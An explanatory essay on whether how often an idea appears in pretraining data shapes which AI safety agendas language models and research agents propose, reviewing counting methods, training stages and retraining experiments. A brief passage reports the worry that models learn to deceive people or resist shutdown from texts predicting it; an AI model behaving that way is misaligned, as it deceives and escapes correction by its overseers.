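# How the frequency of an idea in pretraining data shapes which plans language models propose

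## From counts of text to a proposed plan

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The pretraining frequency of a term or idea is the number of times it appears in that text, or the number of documents that contain it. This can range from a handful to millions.

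People now ask language models to plan research, including research on making AI systems safe, so the effect of frequency matters in practice. If the models' proposals follow how often ideas appear in the pretraining data, most of the machine-run work will go to whatever people wrote about most before developers collected that data, whether or not it deserves it. Otherwise, publishing more about an idea will do little to get it worked on.

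### How a predictor picks up proportions

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, a model assigns a probability to each of the tens of thousands of tokens that could follow. To generate text, the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the training text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

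Under that scoring rule, a model does best when its probabilities match the proportions in the training text. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times, followed 90 times by one word and 10 times by another. If a model gives the common word probability p and the other word 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.9, where it is about 0.33 with natural logarithms. At p = 0.99 the penalty rises to 0.47, because the ten occurrences of the less common word are penalized so heavily, and at p = 1 it is infinite.

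*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) derives the general result that training fits all the next-word distributions in the corpus at once, each weighted by how often its context occurs. High probability therefore means "typical, not correct", because the training objective does not measure truth or the quality of a research idea. Almost every real request is a string of words that never occurred in training, so the model cannot rely on a table of counts. The network represents similar contexts in similar ways, so what it learned in one context carries over to others.

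In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed a consistent false rule, the correct answer received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on model size. This is close to the even split in the text, and most of the shortfall arose because the false answers were slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the correct answer's share rose to 59% at 86 million parameters, though smaller models showed no such preference. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a version of GPT-2 further trained on contradictory facts also came close to a tie, giving the two rival answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. As a fair first approximation, then, a model's probabilities match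 the proportions in its text when the rival ideas are each coherent, as competing research programmes usually are. An idea that exists only as scattered, inconsistent remarks may get a smaller share of the probability than of the text.

These tests concern short answers, and a plan is long. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew many answers to the same question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. In models that had only been through pretraining, the share of answers with the most common meaning was a good guide to how often that meaning was right. For example, when 70% of answers shared that meaning, it was right about 70% of the time. Their explanation is that a mismatch would leave an easy way to reduce the training penalty, and training tends to find those. But the match broke down when models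 reasoned step by step before answering, and also after reinforcement learning on instructions. A research agent reasons step by step and has usually been through that kind of reinforcement learning. Applying proportions from single answers to whole plans is therefore an extrapolation, even if the mechanism behind them is well understood.

### The stages of training

The process described so far is pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Most developers keep their training text private, so the clearest view comes from open-data models, whose developers publish it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such family, from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters of the tokens came from web pages, and most of the rest from academic PDFs, code and mathematics.

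Mid-training continues pretraining's next-word prediction on a smaller, selected mix of text. Olmo 3's mix was 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning, much of it generated by other models. The term is recent and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training in both order and size.

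Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers train the model on examples of instructions carried out well, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. For OLMo-2-32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text and 1.6 billion of post-training text. Post-training can still influence the model more than its volume suggests, because it can make answers that were already likely after pretraining even more likely.

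### Recall, salience, preference and proposal

If frequency affects one thing a model does, that doesn't mean it affects everything, so four outcomes need separate names. The example of a home cook can illustrate all four. Carbonara is a famous Roman pasta dish. Gricia, which is roughly carbonara without the egg, is much less famous, and far fewer recipes and articles mention it.

*Recall* is giving the right answer about something when asked about it. A cook asked what goes into gricia correctly says cured pork, pecorino and black pepper. *Salience* is how readily something comes up when nobody has named it. Asked to name a Roman pasta dish, the cook says carbonara. *Preference* is which of several named options someone chooses. Offered carbonara or gricia, the cook picks gricia, having eaten too much carbonara. A *proposal* is the plan someone puts forward for an open-ended task. Asked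 to plan Friday's dinner for six, the cook suggests lasagne, because it can sit in the oven while the guests arrive.

So the cook knows gricia well, likes it better and still does not make it. Similarly, a language model could explain a research idea accurately on request and rank it above a better-known alternative when both are listed, yet never suggest it. A proposal also depends on things the other three do not, such as the available tools, the time allowed and whatever the model has just read. Evidence that frequency improves recall is therefore weak evidence about what models propose, which has to be measured directly.

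### Safety agendas and research agents

The proposals at issue concern AI safety. A safety agenda is a published research programme meant to make AI systems safe, with named problems and methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a current example. To make AI agents safer, it calls for sandboxing (running an agent in a sealed-off environment), infrastructure for identifying agents, and safety tests designed for agents. Names like these matter here because later documents can repeat them and researchers can count them.

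A research agent is a language model that can search, write and run code, and pursue a research task over many steps without a person supervising each one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a trial in which agents ran hundreds of GPU hours of experiments on questions that human researchers had already worked on. Those researchers remarked that the agents' candidate hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. The agents did not substantively answer the questions, and they settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, even though their instructions required a minimum period of exploration. When an agent commits early, its first proposal matters a great deal. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that a field depends on people who understand it to choose its direction. An agent that picks its own project takes over part of that job.

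### A worked example: agendas A, B and C

Suppose a model's pretraining text contains 1,000 documents on making AI safe. Of these, 900 describe agenda A, 90 describe agenda B and 10 describe agenda C. A researcher opens 100 fresh sessions and asks the model for one safety project in each.

If plans A, B and C make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the relevant text, a model that reproduces those proportions proposes C in 1% of sessions, and there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that C never comes up in 100 sessions. A model that always gives its most likely answer proposes A in all 100. The two models could have learned the same probabilities and differ only in how the software picks from them.

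A setting called temperature covers the range between these cases. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a single token decides the choice of agenda, a temperature of 0.5 turns the split into 99.0%, 1.0% and 0.01%, while a temperature of 2 flattens it to 70%, 22% and 7%. Changing the temperature can therefore make agenda C a rare proposal or one that almost never appears, without any change to the training text. In a fleet of agents, the difference would show up in the effective number of projects, which measures how widely their choices spread.

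The arithmetic counts a document that describes an agenda as one that recommends it, so a long attack on A adds one to A's score. It also assumes that a model asked for a project will propose agendas in the same proportions as the literature at large. But a model learns what follows a given kind of context, and the text that follows "here is what I plan to work on" may contain a different mix of agendas than survey articles do.

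### How researchers count

Counting text requires a public corpus and a way to search it. Researchers usually use the corpora behind the OLMo models or the Pile, an older collection behind the Pythia models. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would be too slow, so Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana" the sorted endings are a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The endings that start with "ana" are adjacent, so the engine finds the first and last of them and gets the count, two, from their positions in the list. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed version that works on raw text.

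The researcher still has to decide what to count. The simplest unit is an occurrence of an exact string, but then one paper that repeats a phrase forty times adds forty to the count. Counting documents removes that distortion. When a name is ambiguous, it helps to use a co-occurrence count, which is the number of passages in which two terms appear together. For example, "debate" is an everyday word and also the name of an AI safety method in which two models argue before a judge. Counting only passages that also contain "AI safety" filters out many of the everyday uses.

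Passages can be whole documents or the fixed-length chunks that a model trains on. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared counts from the two for pairs of terms in known facts and found that they agreed closely, though whole-document counts were slightly higher. The same thing can also appear under several names. When Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted people, places and products across 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training text, they included aliases and used another model to remove ambiguous ones, such as "us" for the United States. Anyone counting agendas would need a similar list of aliases, which would be harder to draw up.

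### What the counts miss

An exact-match count is a lower bound on the number of copies in a corpus. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, points out that a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place is enough to hide a copy. A search for a 140-word paragraph from a famous novel typically returns zero, although the corpus holds many copies of the book. The OLMo-2 index also leaves out the text of that model's final training stage. A count from one corpus may be a poor guide to the count in another. Across 747 sentences from the middle of six novels, the correlation between the OLMo and Pile counts was only 0.15. The corpora agreed on the most famous lines, so counts for very well-known ideas may transfer better, but the low correlation is a reason for caution about using a public corpus to guess what a closed model trained on.

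Paraphrase is a bigger problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's data for items with the same content as programming test problems but different wording. They ran the standard filters for removing test questions from training text, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the matches. The wording of research ideas in ordinary prose probably varies at least as much as that of programming exercises.

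*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its search covers 1.4 trillion tokens, allows for substituted, added and missing words, and usually returns results within 0.3 seconds. However, it relies on the similarity of individual words, and gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity score of about 0.62. It could therefore conflate two rival agendas that use similar vocabulary. It would also still miss an essay that set out an agenda's central idea years before anyone named it.

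The text a model trains on also differs from the text that exists. Ettinger and colleagues began with 38.7 billion web documents that had passed their first filters, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then deliberately repeated some of the remaining pages. In one illustrative case, the bottom 40% of pages by quality score are dropped and each page in the top 5% appears seven times. They also gave extra weight to science and software, which probably increases the share of technical writing on AI safety. Papers from the preprint server arXiv went from 21.4 billion tokens in the source pool to 50.8 billion in the final mix, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks shrank. The arXiv papers stop in April 2023 and the web pages at the end of 2024, so a newer agenda may have a count of zero only because of its age.

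Deduplication and quality filtering can change which agenda ranks first in the worked example. Suppose that 600 of the 900 documents on agenda A are copies of others. Removing them leaves 300 documents for A, 90 for B and 10 for C, or 75%, 22.5% and 2.5% of the total. Suppose also that the quality filter puts every document on B in the top tier, so that each appears seven times in training while the others appear once. B then has 630 of the 940 appearances, or 67%, against 32% for A and 1% for C. A model that always gives its most likely answer would propose B every time, whereas a researcher who had counted pages on the open web would have predicted A.

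## Four explanations of why a model proposes what it does

Suppose a research agent is told to choose its own safety project and proposes agenda A from the worked example. It may have chosen A because A had the most documents, because post-training rewarded plans of that kind, because the instructions pointed towards it, or because it was the best project available. Each explanation has supporters, but most of them were writing about other topics, such as the opinions models express or the fiction models write, so applying their arguments to research plans takes some extrapolation.

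### Frequency

According to the frequency view, models most often propose what people have written about most, so publishing more about an agenda makes later models more likely to propose it. Its keenest supporters are writers who count AI systems as part of their audience. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, argues that much of the value of writing today is "simply to get stuff into LLMs" (large language models), and would pay to have the site gwern.net included in training data. On this argument, people who stop writing in public leave their facts, values and goals out of future models. Gwern also sees a reason to write soon, because models increasingly learn from text generated by other models, so early ideas could shape everything that follows. In an interview for The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, Gwern compared writing to casting a vote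 on what future AI will be like.

The economist Tyler Cowen has more modest aims. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025), he recommends writing for AI systems to teach them things and change their current take on a topic. In another passage of the column, which he posted on Marginal Revolution as *Should you be writing for the AIs?* (2025), he offers what he calls a conjecture, that AIs might be more likely to pass on the ideas of writers who treat them as important. The blogger Goedecke wants to get his ideas into the training data early so that models will relay them to human readers, but he considers it pointless to write in the hope of shaping a future AI's personality.

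These writers mainly want to be in the training data at all. The frequency view depends on the stronger claim that a hundred documents influence a model more than ten do, and that they affect what it suggests unprompted as well as what it knows.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, comes closer to that claim with the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, the worry that models learn to deceive people or resist shutdown from stories and papers predicting that AI will do so. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner called the effect "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real, and at least one pretraining experiment has tested it directly. If text about how AIs behave can change how they behave, text about what safety researchers work on might change what a model does when it acts as a safety researcher. This last step extends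 Turner's idea, and it could be wrong even if Turner's idea is right.

The objection that a single author can't write enough to matter is weaker for a safety agenda than for religion, because the literature on a safety agenda is much smaller. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a model that takes a weighted average of every religious opinion in its training text. An essay in favour of atheism would barely change that average, and only someone prepared to publish thousands of novels would have any influence. In the worked example, ten new documents about agenda C, which a small research group could write in a year, would double its total to 20 out of 1,010. If proposals followed the proportions, C's share would rise from 1% to 2%, and the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 sessions would rise from 63% to 86%.

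The cleanest test would use a fictitious agenda that no existing text mentions. Researchers would train copies of a model on the same data, except that one copy would also see 100 documents about the agenda, another 1,000 and another 10,000. All the documents would describe an idea of the same quality, and the copies would have no access to search. Only the frequency view predicts that copies trained on more of these documents will propose the agenda more often. The smallest number of documents must be enough for the model to explain the agenda correctly. Otherwise every view would predict some increase, because a model can hardly propose an idea it has never learned.

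### Post-training

Supporters of the post-training view accept that pretraining supplies the ideas, but they think ratings and reinforcement learning determine which ones a model proposes. Alexander, in the same Astral Codex Ten essay, expects that "alignment will dominate training data". He argues that companies will train their models to be neutral on religion because it is too sensitive to leave to the pretraining text. Even without such a policy, he argues, training for other traits will affect a model's religious opinions. He thinks training for helpfulness, for example, pulls models towards Buddhism. Companies have no obvious reason to enforce neutrality between safety agendas, so only his argument about side effects applies to those agendas.

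Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a fuller account of how such side effects could arise. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines its personality, preferences and goals. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. If raters reward tidy, checkable answers to everyday questions, for example, training might favour a character who also plans tidy, checkable research, even though nobody rated a research plan. Marks and colleagues also recommend adding examples of admirable AIs to the training data, so they don't treat pretraining as only a source of characters to choose from. They are unsure how complete their account is.

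A formula helps to show how far ratings could outweigh frequency. In a common form of post-training, the developer rewards a model for high ratings and penalizes it for moving away from its earlier probabilities. Let p(x) be the earlier probability of plan x, R(x) its rating and β the weight on the penalty. The probabilities that best balance the two aims are proportional to

p(x) × e^(R(x)/β).

Agenda A begins 90 times as likely as agenda C. For C to become as likely as A, its rating has to be higher than A's by β × ln 90, or about 4.5β. That gap is large when the penalty is heavy, but when the penalty is light, a slight preference among the raters is enough to overturn a ninety-fold difference in frequency.

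But raters may also prefer what is already common. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour answers that were already likely under the pretrained model, even among equally correct ones. If this preference adds α × log p(x) to each plan's rating, the formula contains p(x) raised to the power 1 + α/β instead of p(x), so post-training would exaggerate the effect of frequency. If α equals β and the agendas are otherwise rated alike, agenda A's lead grows exactly as it did at a temperature of 0.5.

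Automated ratings raise a similar problem. Developers often replace human raters with a reward model, a language model trained to predict what people would prefer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that these models keep some of the values of the pretrained models they started as. So even if ratings shape what a model proposes, pretraining text could still have an indirect effect through the reward model.

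Some ideas also appear more often than others in post-training data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concern that this data may represent some groups' opinions more than others without any developer intending it, and that different training methods may treat the same imbalance differently. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno trace one model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to stories in its post-training data. A few thousand example plans could in principle give a model a similar habit of proposing a particular research agenda.

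Some researchers deliberately train models to have a taste in research. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, which they measure by citations. They first train a model on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and year, to predict which paper received more citations. A second model then reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, which the first model compares two at a time. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Matching papers by field and year stops a large field from winning because of its size. It doesn't remove differences in popularity between topics within a field, so a taste learned this way could still favour crowded topics.

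Other researchers doubt that post-training changes a model very deeply. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes most of the changes as superficial, affecting style, such as the use of linking words, more than the substance of an answer. If that holds for plans, an assistant would choose much the same projects as the pretrained model it was built from.

To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers could train two copies of one pretrained model on tasks unrelated to AI safety, rewarding, for example, one for quick measurements and the other for careful theory. Only the post-training view predicts that the copies will then propose different safety agendas when given the same instructions. The training examples must not mention any agenda, because the frequency view could then also explain the difference.

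### Context

According to the context view, an agent's plan depends more on its instructions, tools and reading than on its training. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) attaches great weight to the one or two sentences that set the research area, arguing that changing them changes what an agent's candidate questions are about and that more specific sentences could produce more specific themes. The argument is based on observations made while developing a research system. These were not controlled comparisons, because the model and other parts of the instructions also changed between runs.

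The design of that system shows how much an instruction can ask for. The agent has to write down the first three questions it comes up with and label them as obvious, and none of these can score more than two out of five for non-obviousness. It then lists at least six recent technologies, looks for fields outside computer science where each could help, and writes at least twelve questions, with no more than a third from any one field. Supporters of the frequency view could argue that nobody would need such rules if models didn't have strong defaults, while supporters of the context view could reply that a default matters little if a page of instructions can remove it.

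The general argument for context is that a prompt changes which continuation is most probable, so Marks and colleagues describe it as a condition on the model's predictions. Transformer gives role-play as an example: a prompt that resembles a story about a scheming AI may lead a model to write the schemer's part. The same could happen with agendas. Suppose a prompt requires all work to run on one laptop, and that 9 of the 900 training documents about agenda A describe work on that scale, as do 45 of the 90 about B and 5 of the 10 about C. B accounts for 76% of those 59 documents, A for 15% and C for 8%. The laptop requirement has moved A from first place to second without any change in the training text.

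This example still uses pretraining counts, but for a narrower situation. The context view is therefore compatible with a weak version of the frequency view, in which the instructions determine the area and frequency influences the model's choice within it. None of the sources here claims that context determines everything. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* comes closest, by citing work that attributes differences in originality more to prompts than to models.

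If context matters most, people who want to influence agents should write text that agents will read while working, whether or not it becomes training data. *AI Is Part of Your Online Audience*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes web pages that people already write for language models to read directly. Someone has also written a letter for research agents.

A fair test of the context view must change the context without giving the agent a reason to think differently about the projects. For example, researchers could include a sample plan in the instructions purely to show the required layout, and vary which agenda the sample describes. If the context view is right, agents will lean towards the agenda in the sample, and changing the sample will affect their proposals more than switching to another developer's model. The other three views give no reason to expect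 a layout example to matter that much.

### Merit

Good ideas attract attention, so popularity and quality tend to go together. On the merit view, a capable model proposes well-known agendas because they are good or because it can test them, and it would propose them even if they were less common in its pretraining data. A correlation between document counts and proposals would then show only that human researchers and models recognize the same strengths.

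Part of the case comes from Tong and colleagues, who treat citations as a research community's judgement of which work is worth building on. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) gives a reason why agents might prefer some kinds of safety research. Experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI, because an agent can design one, run it and see whether a number improves. Conceptual work, such as deciding what a safe system should aim for, is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt counts designing new benchmarks and metrics as conceptual work, although the people who do it today often run experiments too. An agent that proposes to improve a score on an existing benchmark may therefore be making a sensible judgement about what it can finish.

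Neither source says that models choose on merit, so support for that part of the view has to come from arguments about more capable AI. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a superintelligence thinking about a question for itself would get far beyond anything his essay could add. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher interviewed by The American Scholar, thinks human writing might have an "uninspiring amount of influence" as AIs rely more on their own reasoning. Both are talking about systems far more capable than the agents that now plan research.

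Turner's remarks in Transformer show why it is hard to tell whether a model proposes an idea because it is good or because it is common in the training data. Models misbehave in ways that closely match what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, the people who made them may have been right, or researchers may look only for the failures they expect. The same three possibilities arise when an agent proposes a well-known agenda. The agent may have been influenced by how often the agenda appears in its training data, the agenda may be well known because it is good, or whoever classified the proposals may have fitted unfamiliar plans into familiar categories.

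The merit view also fails to distinguish projects that are valuable to the field from projects that this agent can easily complete with the time and tools it has. An agent that picks the second kind is behaving reasonably, but its choice is weak evidence about which agenda matters more. And even if A is the best single project, which would justify any one agent's choice of it, a hundred agents that all choose A will probably achieve less than a hundred agents spread across A, B and C.

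To separate the effects of merit and frequency, researchers could invent two agendas and train models on ten times as many documents about the worse one as about the better one. A model should be able to work out the worse agenda's flaw from its description, but no document should mention it. If merit drives proposals, more capable models should propose the better, rarer agenda more often, even when post-training and instructions stay the same. If frequency does, models should still propose the worse agenda more often, however capable they become.

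### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Does frequency cause recall, or only accompany it? The frequency view needs extra documents to make a difference by themselves. Ideas with many documents may also be simpler, older or more closely connected to other things a model knows, and any of these could make them easier to recall.

2. Does frequency carry over from recall to preference? A model could know a common agenda better without ranking it higher. If familiarity does raise its ranking, merit alone can't explain the model's choices.

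3. Does post-training override what pretraining taught? Ratings could replace the preferences a model had after pretraining, leave them mostly intact or make them stronger. Publishing more about an agenda would be a poor way to steer agents in the first case and an effective one in the third.

4. Do research agents crowd where the literature is crowded? Supporters of the frequency and merit views both expect them to, for different reasons. On the context view, agents should gather around whatever their instructions and search results have in common, which may be a topic with few papers.

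5. What do agents choose when someone tells them to do safety research, and can a published agenda change that choice? Only the projects that agents actually put forward can answer this.

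## Does frequency cause recall, or only accompany it?

Some of the early evidence linking frequency to accuracy comes from arithmetic. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan et al., 2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on multiplication problems and counted how often each number appeared in its pretraining text. The model was over 20 percentage points more accurate on problems containing 24 than on those containing the rarer 23, and the gap between the most and least common tenth of the numbers exceeded 70 points. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng et al., 2022) found a similar pattern for trivia. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and over 55% when 10,000 did.

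Rare facts might be harder for reasons other than their rarity. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how people did on similar questions and found that they were most accurate on those with the fewest relevant pretraining documents. But these people had a relevant Wikipedia article in front of them, and articles on obscure subjects are shorter. Their scores show that the answers were easy to look up, not that they were easy to remember.

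### What counts can predict

More recent work looked inside the models. Merullo and colleagues studied 24 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital and which instrument a musician plays. As a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it represents each word as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. Call the list for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer s, and call the final list, from which the model produces "trumpet", o. The researchers looked for a matrix W and a list b such that

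o ≈ Ws + b

for every musician. They estimated W by measuring how small changes in s affected o, averaged over eight examples. If the same W and b also work for other musicians, the model has a linear representation of the relation, meaning that one simple calculation leads from any musician to the right instrument.

The causality score measures whether the model's answers depend on that calculation. The researchers used W to work out how to edit the numbers for Miles Davis so that the model should name another musician's instrument. The score is the share of such edits that produce the intended answer, such as "guitar".

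This score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times that a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the pretraining text, but only at 0.66 with counts of the subjects alone and 0.59 with counts of the objects. Text that connects two things therefore seems to matter more than text that mentions only one of them. If the same holds for safety agendas, a document that links an agenda to a problem or a method will improve recall more than one that only mentions the agenda's name.

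Over 90% of the edits worked once the average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B, whether the model reached that count early or late in training. The smallest model needed the highest count, but three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on size. A model can also know a fact without reaching the threshold. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the constellation a star belongs to with 84% accuracy, although the star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Just 44% of the edits worked for that relation, so the model must have another way of recalling some rare facts.

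Researchers can also use these measurements to estimate counts for models whose parameters are public but whose training text is not. Merullo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the measurements from OLMo-7B and used it to predict how often various answers appeared in GPT-J's training text. Its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for predictions based on GPT-J's answer probabilities. Some errors were much larger. For example, it predicted that the constellation Boötes appeared 974,550 times, but the true count was 2,817.

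*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tracked OLMo-7B's recall of 1,197 facts in 12 languages during training. After 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.93. Counts predicted the recall of individual facts less well. In English, a cutoff of 108 documents correctly classified 82% of facts as recalled or not, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting recall for every fact would have been almost as accurate.

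In the other languages, the model often recalled facts that fell below the frequency cutoff. In Catalan it got 384 such facts right. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. An agenda with few documents under its own name might similarly benefit from a large literature on the same idea under another name. However, the transfer in the study was limited and mostly involved names of people, places and things, which often look alike across languages.

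The order in which a question mentions two things can also affect a model's answer. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, asked models yes-or-no questions about relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage. They picked couples in which one spouse had at least 100,000 mentions in the pretraining text and the other at most about 1,000. OLMo2-32B confirmed 70.9% of these marriages when the question began with the famous spouse, but only 45.0% when it began with the obscure one. When both spouses were famous, the two orders gave 66.6% and 67.3%.

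Both versions of a question concern the same marriage, so the difficulty of the fact can't explain the gap. He and colleagues suspect that famous people usually come first in sentences, in which case the training data would contain one order much more often than the other. But the correct answer was always yes, and a model that tended to answer yes whenever a famous name came first would produce much the same result.

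The work closest to research agendas concerns academic references. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fields with millions of published works to niches with fewer than 50. They scored the references by whether the title, authors, year and other details matched a real publication. For 16 models of known size, a formula with two variables explained 60% of the variation in the scores:

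quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ).

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because of that shape, extra published works help most when a model gets about half the details right, and make little difference when it gets nearly all or nearly none of them right.

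On a linear approximation, the score rose by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in works on a topic and, within the Llama family, by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in parameters. If the slope for works applied to the worked example, agenda A's ninety-fold lead over agenda C would raise the score by only about 0.16. These are correlations, and S counts publications, which are only a proxy for training documents. The models also chose which ten references to give, so the scores partly reflect salience.

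*MemoReason* (2026) found no clear link between how common the names in a document were and how much replacing them hurt a model's answers. The researchers gave OLMo-3-7B-Think 100 documents to answer questions about, then replaced the names with invented ones. If familiar names help a model, replacing the most common ones should have hurt its answers most, but the correlation was −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero. The model could read what it needed in the documents, so it had less use for memory. A research agent that reads papers before it plans is in a similar position.

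### Changing the training text

To separate frequency from everything that tends to come with it, researchers have to change the training text and retrain the model. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents they had matched to a sample of trivia questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many matching documents and hardly changed on those with few. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also lost a great deal of other text about the same people and places.

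In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) made much smaller changes. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They chose at random whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the items with many copies were, on average, no simpler than the rest. How well a model memorized an item depended on the item's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, so the same number of copies had less effect in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion. Models could also forget inserted text if it stopped appearing. For a model of a given size, an agenda with a fixed number of documents may become harder to recall as developers train on more text.

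Memorizing a passage isn't quite the same as learning a fact from many documents that word it differently. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-stage method to study facts in ordinary training text, with OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters.

They first select facts that the model learned during a particular stretch of training. OLMo's developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. A fact qualifies if the model got it wrong at every checkpoint before the end of the stretch, then got it right at every checkpoint until a set later point. This rule excludes most lucky guesses.

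Next, they search the text from that stretch for documents that might have taught the model the fact. For "the capital of France is Paris", these are the documents that mention both France and Paris.

Finally, they replace those documents with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length, and resume training from the checkpoint before the stretch. Everything else stays in its original order. Even identical training runs differ slightly, so they repeat each run several times. To test whether extra documents help, they take facts the model originally learned in the following stretch and move the matching documents forward.

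| Change to the text | Share of documents replaced | Effect on recall of the chosen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that mention both names | 0.5–4.7% | Falls, but stays 31 to 67 points above always guessing the most common answer |
| Remove documents that mention either name | 17–44% | No sign of learning remains |
| Add documents that mention both names | 1.3–9.9% | Rises, but some facts remain unlearned |

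Recall of other facts barely changed, so the effects came from the chosen documents rather than from general disruption. But the documents that mention both names account for only part of the learning. Earlier training had included other documents about the same facts, and the model may have learned some facts by combining texts that each mention only one of the names. Matching by names is also imprecise, since a document can mention France and Paris without indicating that Paris is the capital.

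Many exam questions aren't about a pair of names, so Nadkarni and colleagues used search methods to find up to 1,000 relevant documents for each of these questions. Removing the documents found by keyword search cut the smaller model's accuracy on a set of science questions from 90% to 48%. Moving such documents forward raised the larger model's accuracy on another selection from 12% to 59%. The 12% is below the 25% expected from guessing because they had picked questions the model was still getting wrong. Both effects are large but again incomplete.

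All these changes affected short stretches of early training. Since models can forget text that stops appearing, the results don't show how much of the difference would last until the end of training. The method also works on more than facts. When the researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions, the models relied less on those stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun referred to.

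### When more repetition lowers recall

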